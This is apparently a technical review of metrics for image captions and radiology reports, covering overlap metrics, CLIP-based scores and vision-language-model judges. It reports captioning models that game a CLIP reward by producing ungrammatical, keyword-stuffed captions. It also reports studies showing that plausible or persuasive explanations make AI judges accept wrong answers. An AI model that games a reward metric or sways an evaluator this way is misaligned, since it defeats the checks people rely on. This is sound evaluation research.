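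No comparison with a reference report can detect a finding that both reports miss. RadRef, proposed by Schwartz and colleagues, checks the report against the X-ray instead. It asks a vision-language model whether each of 69 findings is present and whether it is absent, then compares the resulting probabilities with the report's claims. Without a reference, it agreed with the radiologists on 73.1 percent of pairs in ReXVal, close to GREEN's result. To check that the image mattered, Schwartz and colleagues also scored the reports against other patients' X-rays, and agreement was much lower. RadRef depends on how well the model recognises each finding, and it does not assess location or severity.

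### When overlap metrics rank systems correctly

Developers often use these metrics only to compare systems' average scores, so random errors on individual texts may not matter. If chance differences in wording typically shift the score of one caption by 0.3 points, they shift the average of 5,000 captions by only about 0.004. But if one system writes in a style closer to the references, every caption benefits, so averaging does not remove its advantage, however large the test set is.

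Rohrbach and colleagues' results show both effects. In 18 of the 21 pairs among their seven models without CIDEr or adversarial training, the model with the higher CIDEr score also hallucinated less. These models differed considerably in how well they recognised images, and a model with better recognition tends to match more of the references' words and invent fewer objects. CIDEr was a useful guide to truthfulness here, although it doesn't measure it. But in five comparisons of a model with and without CIDEr training, the version with the higher score hallucinated less only once.

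Overlap metrics can also make coarse distinctions between radiology systems. In early tests, BLEU correctly ranked five report generators above a baseline that picked reports at random. BERTScore did not, although its scores for individual reports agreed better with radiologists' judgments.

The defence therefore holds best when systems differ widely in quality, write in a similar style to the references and were not trained on the metric. It is weakest when comparing strong systems of similar quality, where style can easily outweigh a small difference in accuracy. In THumB, CIDEr even ranked human captions below those of VinVL-large, which had been trained on CIDEr. A developer who wants to know whether a new version invents more objects or misses more diagnoses needs to count those errors separately, on images like those the system will be used on.

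## Metrics that compare a text directly with the image

An image-text similarity metric uses the image, so it can reward a true detail that no reference mentions and penalise a false one. But scores from the older metrics of this kind depend mostly on which things a caption names, and much less on how many there are, how they are arranged or whether the sentence is grammatical.

### How the scores are calculated

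Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built their metric on CLIP's two separate networks, called encoders. The image encoder divides a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and converts it into a vector v of 512 numbers. The text encoder converts the caption, with the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, into a vector c of the same length. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

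A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues observed values between roughly 0 and 0.4. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1, so a caption with a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.75. This doesn't change the order of the captions or make small differences more reliable. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the cosine's narrow range hides partial mismatches in long texts, and uses the raw similarity only as an input to a further step fitted to human judgments.

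RefCLIPScore also passes the reference texts through the text encoder. It finds the largest cosine between the caption and any reference, then takes the harmonic mean of that cosine and CLIPScore. If the largest cosine is 0.80, the caption above gets 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80), or 0.77.

PAC-S uses the same formula as CLIPScore with a multiplier of 2, but its developers trained CLIP further on machine-generated images and captions. They did so because CLIP had learned from web alt-texts, which differ a good deal from captions (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*).

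Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021) built *UMIC* by training UNITER, a model that processes the image and the text together, to score human captions above bad ones. They made the bad captions by replacing about 30 percent of the words, repeating or removing words, shuffling the word order, or taking a caption from another image. This training directly rewards sensitivity to grammar, which CLIP's training does not.

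### What CLIP learns from matching

During training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and has to work out which belong together. For image j, the loss to be minimised is

L_j = −log( exp(a s_jj) / Σ_k exp(a s_jk) )

Here s_jk is the cosine similarity between image j and caption k, and a is a scale factor. The loss is small once the right caption is clearly closer to the image than every other caption in the batch. A corresponding loss applies to each caption.

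Suppose one image shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions describe kitchens, beaches and football matches. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right caption. If that caption has a similarity of 0.30, the 999 others have 0.15 each and a is 100, the loss is only 0.0003. Learning which one eats the other would barely reduce CLIP's loss further, unless the batch included "the grass is eating the horse". Similarly, learning counts or negation helps only when the batch contains a nearly identical scene with a different number of things or with something missing. Learning grammar helps even less, because the captions of other images are usually just as grammatical as the right one.

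Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and found that most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before. CLIP chose a true caption over one with the two objects reversed 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It chose the original caption over four reordered versions 46 percent of the time on MSCOCO captions, compared with 20 percent for guessing. CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order.

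The researchers then trained CLIP further, adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers and including similar images in each batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, reached 81 percent on reversed objects and 86 percent on reordered captions, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the choice of training examples.

### One wrong object

The FOIL dataset contains MSCOCO captions with one noun changed to a plausible but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". For each of 32,000 images, Hessel and colleagues paired a true caption with its altered version and counted how often each metric scored the true one higher. They gave the reference-based metrics either one or four other captions of the same image.

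| Metric | Accuracy with one reference (%) | Accuracy with four references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| SPICE | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| METEOR | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| CIDEr | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| BERTScore | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0 | 92.6 |

Only BERTScore and RefCLIPScore beat CLIPScore with one reference, though CIDEr also does with four. The test suits overlap metrics unusually well. The two captions differ by only one noun, so the differences in style that skew their scores elsewhere can't arise, and the references often mention the same object.

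Newer metrics do better still. Hirano and colleagues report 89.9 percent for PAC-S and 96.7 percent for their own metric, Pearl, trained on human ratings. On this evidence, similarity metrics seem good at detecting false claims.

### Small errors in plausible sentences

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, got a very different result using errors made by a real model. They asked ALBEF, a vision-language model, questions about photographs and kept the answers that matched none of the human answers. A language model then turned each question and its wrong answer into one sentence, and the question and its right answer into another. The two sentences shared most of their words.

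Over 38,383 pairs, CLIPScore failed to rank the true sentence higher in 46.34 percent of cases, UMIC in 45.99 percent and PAC-S in 46.84 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. On a sample of 2,000 pairs, the majority choice of five people was wrong in 15.4 percent of cases.

Mislabelled answers don't explain the metrics' result. Ahmadi and Agrawal checked 100 answers marked as wrong and found that 10 were right. If the metrics performed at chance on pairs with mislabelled answers, their failure rate on the other pairs would still be about 46 percent.

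A metric can pass FOIL and fail here because the errors are different. FOIL's false noun usually names something that isn't in the picture, a mismatch CLIP learned to detect, whereas ALBEF's wrong answers often name something that is in the picture. For example, when asked about the colour of someone's yellow trousers, ALBEF might answer "red" because there is a red car in the photograph. Each word of the sentence then matches something in the image, although the sentence is false.

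The results by type of question support this explanation. For questions about animals, CLIPScore averaged 0.544 for correct answers and 0.436 for incorrect ones. For "how many" questions the averages were 0.468 and 0.475, and for questions about the time they were 0.405 and 0.469, so the incorrect answers scored higher. (All the scores from this study are on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 within each experiment.)

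The pairs are also deliberately hard, because they include only questions that a capable model got wrong. A failure rate of 46 percent would therefore be too high an estimate for ordinary captions. The rate is more relevant to a developer comparing strong models, whose remaining errors are probably of this kind.

#### Nonsense, negation and word order

In another experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal replaced the right answer with the name of an object in the picture, which produced nonsensical sentences. For one photograph, "The color of the grass is giraffe" got a CLIPScore of 0.736, while the true sentence, with "brown", got 0.405. On average, the nonsensical sentences scored 0.526, the true ones 0.501, and those with a plausible but wrong answer 0.474. PAC-S also scored the nonsensical sentences higher than the true ones, but UMIC did not.

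They also compared true sentences with negated ones and with shuffled ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric failed to rank the correct sentence higher.

| Altered sentence | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 46.3 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Negated | 41.4 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| Words shuffled | 34.3 | 9.2 | 43.1 |

UMIC comes closest to the commonly suspected fault of favouring fluency over factual accuracy. It nearly always detects scrambled wording but rarely detects a wrong fact, because its training used shuffled captions as bad examples, among others. Even CLIPScore detects shuffling more often than a wrong answer. However, shuffling damages the whole sentence, while a wrong answer may change only one word, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

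A further experiment compares completeness with word order more directly. Ahmadi and Agrawal wrote simple sentences naming one, two or three objects that were in the image, such as "There is a person and a sports ball." The average CLIPScore was 0.449 for one object, 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three. Shuffling the words of the three-object sentences lowered their average only to 0.540, still above the average for well-formed two-object sentences. Adding a third correct object therefore raised CLIPScore more than shuffling lowered it, which agrees with the metric's slight lean towards completeness in the human ratings. UMIC's score, by contrast, hardly changed with the number of objects, and every shuffled version averaged less than every well-formed one.

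### Training on a CLIP reward

A metric this insensitive to wording becomes a problem when researchers train a model to maximise it. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) hoped that CLIPScore would encourage more specific captions than CIDEr, which rewards mentioning the common objects that appear in references. The captions did become more specific, but they also became ungrammatical. One, for a photograph of aircraft at an airport, ended with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

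The captions had an average CLIPScore of 0.860, compared with 0.759 for captions from a model trained on CIDEr, but their CIDEr score was 11.2, compared with 124.9 for that model. When CLIP was used to retrieve the photograph that matched a caption, it ranked the right one first for 42.5 percent of these captions, compared with 29.5 percent of human captions.

To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a small network to CLIP's text encoder and trained it to distinguish human captions from versions with repeated, missing, inserted or reordered words. Its output g is the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward was

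R = 2 × CLIPScore + g

Moving g from 0 to 1 adds as much to the reward as raising CLIPScore by 0.5, which is about five times the gap between the two models above. With this heavy weight on grammar, the repetition largely disappeared and CIDEr recovered to 71.0, while CLIPScore fell to 0.793. People preferred the new captions in 51 percent of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model's captions in 31 percent, with the rest tied. The researchers asked which caption was better overall and which better described the background, objects, attributes and relations. They did not count false claims, so it is unclear whether the captions became more truthful as well as more detailed.

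*Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that a model and human readers can differ in how well they identify an image from its caption. Each caption had to identify one photograph among ten similar ones. The researchers tuned several captioning methods to maximise the accuracy of a version of ALBEF trained for this kind of retrieval. With captions from one older method, ALBEF found the right photograph 77.5 percent of the time, while people found it 54.0 percent of the time. With human-written captions, people did better than ALBEF, at 81.7 percent compared with 74.2 percent.

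Fried and colleagues then retuned the older method to produce more fluent captions, raising its average fluency rating from 3.59 to 4.54 out of 5. ALBEF's accuracy fell to 73.2 percent, while people's rose to 63.7 percent. The human figures are uncertain by several points because they come from only 100 sets of photographs, but a gain of nearly 10 points is hard to dismiss. Bad wording had made the captions harder for people to use, and a developer who relied on ALBEF would have chosen the worse setting.

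In both studies, optimising for image-text similarity produced text that was not fluent enough, whereas one would expect a score that favours fluent wording to do the opposite.

### Newer similarity metrics

Since 2025, developers have extended these metrics to longer texts and trained them on more kinds of wrong captions. *SPECS* raises CLIP's limit from 77 to 248 tokens and uses captions that grow one detail at a time. It trains the model to raise the similarity score between caption and image when the added detail is true, and to lower it when the detail comes from another image's caption. In a test on separate data, a wrong detail lowered the score in 90.4 percent of cases, against 68.3 percent for the original CLIP.

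The paper also repeated the word-order test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so readers can compare sensitivity to wrong details with sensitivity to word order. Random guessing would score 50 percent in the left-hand column and 20 percent in the right-hand one.

| Model | Wrong detail lowers the similarity (%) | Original word order preferred, MSCOCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 47.3 |
| SigLIP | 76.3 | 33.0 |
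| DCI | 63.6 | 94.5 |
| NegCLIP | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| SPECS | 90.4 | 75.2 |

The two abilities are largely separate. SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, detects more wrong details than CLIP but is worse at word order. DCI, a version of CLIP trained on dense descriptions, detects fewer wrong details than CLIP but is better at word order. The right-hand column measures more than grammar, because one of the four reorderings swaps nouns and adjectives and can leave a grammatical but false sentence.

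The 90.4 percent for SPECS also overstates how well it detects errors. A detail taken at random from another image is easy to reject. In training, the developers also shuffled the words of 90 percent of the wrong details, so the model could learn to reject jumbled text instead of false claims. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, tested SPECS on harder errors. Their own metric, BEiTScore, processes image and text together. They first trained it to distinguish true captions from fluent false ones written by a language model, and from captions with repeated or shuffled words. They then trained it on human ratings.

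The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric preferred the true caption, using the larger version where there are two. The errors in the last row come late in long descriptions; the others are in short captions.

| Error in the false caption | CLIPScore | PAC-S++ | SPECS | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 96.2 | 97.8 | 79.7 | 93.8 |
| Object added | 91.4 | 94.9 | 38.4 | 86.9 |
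| Attribute replaced | 84.9 | 87.4 | 70.7 | 89.0 |
| Relation replaced | 70.8 | 77.3 | 57.3 | 85.9 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.6 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 88.6 |
| Error after the 77th token | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 90.7 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S++, a later version of PAC-S, are excellent at recognising wrong objects, slightly better even than BEiTScore. They are much weaker on relations and swapped objects. They score zero in the last row because they cut off the text at 77 tokens, so the true and false versions get identical scores. BEiTScore is also better at counting, with 85.7 percent on one balanced test against 62.0 percent for CLIPScore.

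SPECS usually scores a caption higher when an invented object is added. One likely reason is that its training objective gives true additions ten times the weight of false ones, which may have led it to score additions higher in general. Its retrieval results are consistent with this. In one collection of long captions, the model found the caption for a given image 0.3 percent of the time, down from 75.8 percent before the special training. *SPECS* attributes this drop to captions that the model rates as similar to a great many images, which means their scores depend more on the text than on the image.

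Despite this preference for invented objects, SPECS correlates much better than CLIPScore with people's ratings of long captions (Pearson's r of 0.52 against 0.22). Gomes and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained BEiTScore on human ratings alone, without the false captions. Its accuracy on errors after the 77th token fell from 90.7 to 73.7 percent, but its correlation with the Polaris ratings barely changed (0.62 instead of 0.63), so the correlation alone would have given a developer little reason to include the false captions.

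Gomes and colleagues trained BEiTScore on shuffled and repeated text but did not report how well it detects such text, so its sensitivity to grammar is unknown. BEiTScore also often fails on Winoground, a test in which a metric must match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. It matched both pairs correctly in 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for CLIPScore and 85.5 percent for humans.

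*BEiTScore++* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026), a successor by the same researchers, adds a range to each score to show how uncertain it is. The ranges widen when the image is moderately blurred or is an artwork unlike the training photographs. They were meant to contain the human rating in 90 percent of cases, and did so in 81 to 98 percent on benchmarks similar to the training data, but less often on unfamiliar data. A developer could use the ranges to decide which captions a person should check, though a narrow range is least trustworthy on unfamiliar images, where checking matters most.

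## Vision-language models as judges

A VLM judge can in principle check every claim in a text against the image, including the counts and relations that similarity metrics often miss. On MMHE's short captions, judges' scores agreed with human ratings of correctness better than CIDEr or CLIPScore did. Judges can match human ratings most easily when the more detailed text is also the more accurate one. When people preferred the less detailed of two answers, several judges usually chose the more detailed one.

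### How a judge produces a score

Most judges are general-purpose vision-language models whose prompt includes a list of criteria and who generate their verdict as text. A judge can score one answer, choose between two or rank several. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for all three. The model first reasons about the answers and then gives each a score from 1 to 10. A short program then rescales a single score, compares two or sorts several.

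Other set-ups have the judge give its verdict without reasoning first. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), which studies judges for image generation, starts the judge's reply with text such as "Overall Rating:", so that the first token the judge generates is the verdict.

The prompts usually combine several criteria. A common one lists accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Park and colleagues' prompt has almost the same list and adds a warning against bias from length or style. The prompt in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, adapted from the benchmark VL-RewardBench, lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance.

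Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, argue that only accuracy, of the five criteria in the common prompt, requires the image. This is slightly too strict because relevance can also depend on the image, but a judge can reasonably assess helpfulness, depth and detail from the text alone. None of these prompts specifies how much extra detail makes up for a factual error, so that weighting is left to the model.

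### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues tested eight judges on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They used 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark that ranges from photo captions to mathematics and infographics, and 1,247 harder pairs from VL-RewardBench. Accuracy again means agreement with people's choices.

In one pair, the question is about the name of a park. One answer explains that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the image didn't show a name.

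The invented answer is the more informative one. Informativeness here means how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, whether or not the additions are true. GPT-4o labelled every pair for informativeness, using the question and both answers but not the image. Its instructions were to ignore correctness and choose the more informative answer, with no ties. People who labelled 100 pairs from each benchmark in the same way agreed with GPT-4o on 91 percent of pairs in one benchmark and 94 percent in the other (kappa 0.82 and 0.88).

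The labels divide the pairs into two subsets, according to whether people preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between them:

informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where people preferred the less informative answer

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o had a bias of 59.0 points towards the more informative answer. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would have a bias of 100 points, and one that chose at random would have a bias of zero.

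Its accuracy over all pairs was 66.45 percent, which sounds moderately good. But people preferred the less informative answer in only 32 percent of pairs. If a is the accuracy on the other 68 percent and b the accuracy on these, then

0.68a + 0.32b = 66.45 and a − b = 59.0

so a = 66.45 + 0.32 × 59.0 ≈ 85.3 and b ≈ 26.3. The paper reports the same two figures. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 55.8 percent, close to guessing. When Zou and colleagues balanced the data by removing pairs, the judges' accuracy was indeed around 55 percent.

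These figures also show that GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in about 82 percent of pairs. It did so in 85.3 percent of pairs where people chose that answer too and in 73.7 percent where they didn't. People chose the more informative answer in 68 percent of pairs, so a rule that always picked it would have matched them that often without using the image. The best of the eight judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched them slightly less often, at 67.6 percent.

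The table gives the results for five judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column is the plain average of the first two.

| Judge | Accuracy, more informative preferred (%) | Accuracy, less informative preferred (%) | Bias (points) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
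| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 53.9 |

A judge with low bias can still be inaccurate. Phi-4-multimodal has the smallest bias in the table but also the lowest balanced accuracy, because more of its errors fall on pairs where the informative answer was better.

#### Does the judge need the image?

Zou and colleagues define a judge's image reliance score as its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored about one percentage point (66.45 − 65.46). The six judges they tested this way scored from −1.0 to 2.9 points on that benchmark and from 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. They conclude that judges make almost no use of images.

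Their other results make this conclusion look too strong. Informativeness bias was consistently larger without the image, by up to 18.6 points, so the image must have changed many verdicts. It helped most on the minority of pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. If the image raises a judge's overall accuracy by 1 point and lowers its bias by 18.6 points, then with the 68 to 32 split, accuracy must have risen by 13.6 points on the smaller subset and fallen by 5.0 on the larger one, and these changes nearly cancel in the total.

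A low image reliance score therefore means that the image adds little to the judge's accuracy on a particular mixture of pairs. The judge may still use the image, so tests that blank or swap the image have to examine the verdicts themselves, not just their accuracy.

#### How well the test isolates truth

The formula gives people a bias of zero only because their own choices define the subsets. A second group of people would disagree with some of the labels, perhaps more often when the first group had preferred the plainer answer. Without measuring the second group's bias, it is hard to tell how much of a judge's 59-point bias is excessive.

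Random labelling errors alone would make even a perfect judge appear somewhat biased. Suppose that the more informative answer is really better in 70 percent of pairs and that annotators mislabel 5 percent of all pairs at random. The labels would then show the same 68 to 32 split as this benchmark. A perfect judge would agree with 97.8 percent of the labels in the larger subset but only 89.1 percent in the smaller one, where mislabelled pairs make up a larger share. The resulting apparent bias of 8.7 points is far below GPT-4o's result but too large to ignore when comparing judges.

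Zou and colleagues corrected labels they considered wrong before running their tests, which should reduce this problem. One of the mistakes suggests that people have the bias too. The question was how many flags were visible in a street scene. One answer gave 27, and another said there were too many to count. Annotators had preferred the exact number, although the picture clearly contains many more flags than that.

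People can also prefer a less informative answer for reasons other than truth. In another example, the question is what fills a balloon, and people prefer an answer that mentions a light gas to a longer one that never addresses the question. A judge that chooses the longer answer makes a mistake about relevance, but the bias score counts it the same as accepting an invented park name.

GPT-4o served as both labeller and judge, which could inflate its measured bias if it applied the same standard of informativeness in both roles. This is less of a concern because Llama's bias was nearly as large and the human check supports the labels. The judges' age matters more, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and even Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the models available in late 2026.

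### How much is due to length?

More informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for information. Zou and colleagues calculated length bias with the same formula, grouping the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both cases much less than the model's informativeness bias.

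They then tried to remove the influence of length. GPT-4o rewrote the shorter answer in each pair to match the longer one, using only repetition and wordier phrasing, and the researchers kept the pairs that ended up within five words of each other. Informativeness bias fell in all four judges they tested but remained large:

- GPT-4o: from 59.0 to 44.6 points
- Llama-3.2-Vision-90B: from 52.9 to 40.2
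- Gemini 2.5 Flash: from 40.6 to 33.7
- LLaVA-1.6-34B: from 60.2 to 36.7

Length therefore seems to explain part of the preference but not most of it. The exact share is uncertain because padding an answer with repetition makes it worse as well as longer. The less informative answer is usually shorter, so it received most of the padding, and a judge might reasonably have marked it down for that. The bias that remains after padding could therefore be too high an estimate of the effect of information alone.

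*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures length bias against how often people choose the longer response, which the previous test does not do. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less. When people rated two responses as equal but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7 percent of the time. Length bias thus varies a good deal between models, and people also have some of it.

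More attention to the image may not be enough to correct this. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) studied models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Attention to the image was 9 percent higher for long wrong options than for short correct ones, but the models still tended to choose the long ones. This is consistent with a model processing the image and then giving the text more weight, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

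### Correcting the answers before comparing them

If a judge can often answer the question correctly itself, one way to reduce its bias is to have it answer first and use that answer as a reference. For GPT-4o, this lowered the bias but also slightly lowered overall accuracy. The reference is usually short, and the judge began to reject true details because the reference didn't contain them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked down an answer that described a car as electric or hybrid, although a charging cable was visible in the picture.

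Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH to avoid this problem. The judge works in two passes:

1. It checks both answers against the image, corrects their errors, removes unsupported claims and merges the results into one text, called the anchor.
2. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

For example, if an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which model it is, the anchor describes it as a commercial airliner whose exact model can't be confirmed. The anchor keeps the true details from both answers, so the judge has less reason to treat them as made up.

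The table shows how the two remedies changed GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Method | Overall accuracy (%) | More informative preferred (%) | Less informative preferred (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across the eight judges and both benchmarks. The strongest judges generally gained most, probably because they write better anchors. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since asking GPT-4o to describe the image before judging slightly lowered its accuracy compared with the standard prompt.

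Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o is wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer. Sometimes the anchor contains the same error as one of the answers. For a chart showing 5,200 million likes, GPT-4o copied the figure of 5.2 million from the wrong answer into the anchor and then chose that answer because it matched. The method also takes about twice as long, for example 7.5 seconds per pair instead of 3.9 with one of the smaller judges.

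### Plausible answers with false visual details

The pairs in these benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Park and colleagues used controlled edits to isolate errors about the image. For each correct answer, a strong model such as GPT-5 listed a few visual details the answer depended on, like a count, a colour or a position. A model then wrote two false versions. One changed visual details but kept the structure of the reasoning, and the other changed visual details and added reasoning errors. The researchers discarded any version whose final answer was still correct.

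The judges that Park and colleagues tested distinguished the correct answer from the version with both kinds of error more than 80 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual details were wrong. Park and colleagues infer that judges depend on faults they can find in the text. That is probably part of the explanation, but an answer with two kinds of error also gives a judge more chances to notice that something is wrong.

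Perceptual judgment bias is a judge's failure to score the correct answer above one with false visual details. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made this error in 30.5 percent of comparisons, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, in 23.5 percent.

To find the cause, they also asked each judge the original question directly. If the judge answered incorrectly, they attributed its faulty judgment to misreading the image. If it answered correctly but had still failed to prefer the correct answer, they concluded that it had relied on the description in the text.

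| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Answered correctly but trusted the text (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

More than half of the first two judges' errors came on questions they could answer themselves, as in the park example. Weak vision may still matter at least as much, because a judge can have a higher error rate on the questions it can't answer. If Qwen2.5-VL answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, for example, its judging error rate would be about 21 percent on those questions and 70 percent on the rest. The direct question is also an imperfect check, since a model can answer it correctly without noticing the detail that the edit changed.

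One of the paper's examples illustrates how a judge can rely on the text. The question is how many hospital beds per 1,000 people Russia has, based on an infographic, and the answer given is 8.2. A human rater scored the answer 1 out of 5. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking gave it full marks after describing a bar for Russia at 8.2. After further training, the same model found no bar for Russia and marked the answer incorrect.

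#### Training a judge on edited answers

The bottom row of the table shows Perception-Judge, which is Flex-Judge after training with reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets for this training, each with a correct answer, a version with false visual details, and a version with false details and faulty reasoning. The judge scored all three. The reward was 1 for ranking them in that order, two thirds or one third for a partly correct order, and 0 for the reverse order.

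Errors from trusting the text fell by nearly half, from 14.1 to 7.6 percent, while errors from misreading the image fell by less than a third. We would expect this pattern if the training mainly taught the judge to use what it could already recognise. But the test answers contained the same kind of edits as the training answers, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise edited text. That would help less with the errors that models make on their own.

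The improvement was smaller on ordinary answers with human ratings. Flex-Judge's overall correlation with those ratings rose from 0.404 to 0.466 for single scores, and its accuracy on pairs, excluding ties, rose from 62.3 to 64.5 percent.

A further experiment suggests that the edited answers contributed little to this improvement. Training the same model on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers gave a correlation of 0.454. Training it on an equal amount of edited data with the same type of reward gave 0.458, and rewarding the order of all three answers raised this to 0.476. The edited data may matter more for detecting visual errors, which these correlations don't measure.

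### Explanations that make wrong answers acceptable

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the explanation beside each answer, whereas even controlled edits to an answer change what the judge has to assess. Their test uses 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to hallucinate. Fourteen judges, including several from 2026, saw the image and classified each answer as definitely or probably correct or incorrect.

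GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and most of the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. Some explanations were plain justifications or step-by-step reasoning, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. The two controls were a generic passage about "key visual elements" that could accompany any answer, and the reasoning for a different question from the same field.

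| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic passage | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Adding an ordinary justification to wrong answers lowered their rejection rate by 12.7 points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect, it accepted 36 to 39 percent when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10 percent when they came with the generic passage.

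Judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of correct answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The quantity d′ measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones, and c measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind.

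For Qwen3-VL-8B, a plain justification lowered W from 40.6 to 17.7 percent and R from 20.7 to 4.8 percent. Its c fell by 0.77, while d′ rose slightly, by 0.16. Across the 14 judges, explanations mainly increased leniency, since c fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, and d′ did not clearly change.

If only one of two equally accurate systems explains its answers, this leniency gives it an advantage. The leniency matters little if every system explains its answers in the same way. In the main test, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single text, as most chatbots do.

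#### Fluency or plausibility?

Fluent writing alone was not enough to make judges accept an answer. They became much more likely to reject an answer when it came with reasoning for another question, although that reasoning was on average as fluent as the genuine step-by-step reasoning because both came from the same collection of texts. The generic passage, about as long as the other explanations, also made judges slightly stricter. It scored as more fluent than the others on a common automatic measure, but human raters found it less readable.

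Rhetoric made no clear difference either. Explanations that used threats reduced how often the judges rejected wrong answers by about as much as densely factual ones did. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between how rhetorical the text was and how much it misled the judges was 0.00.

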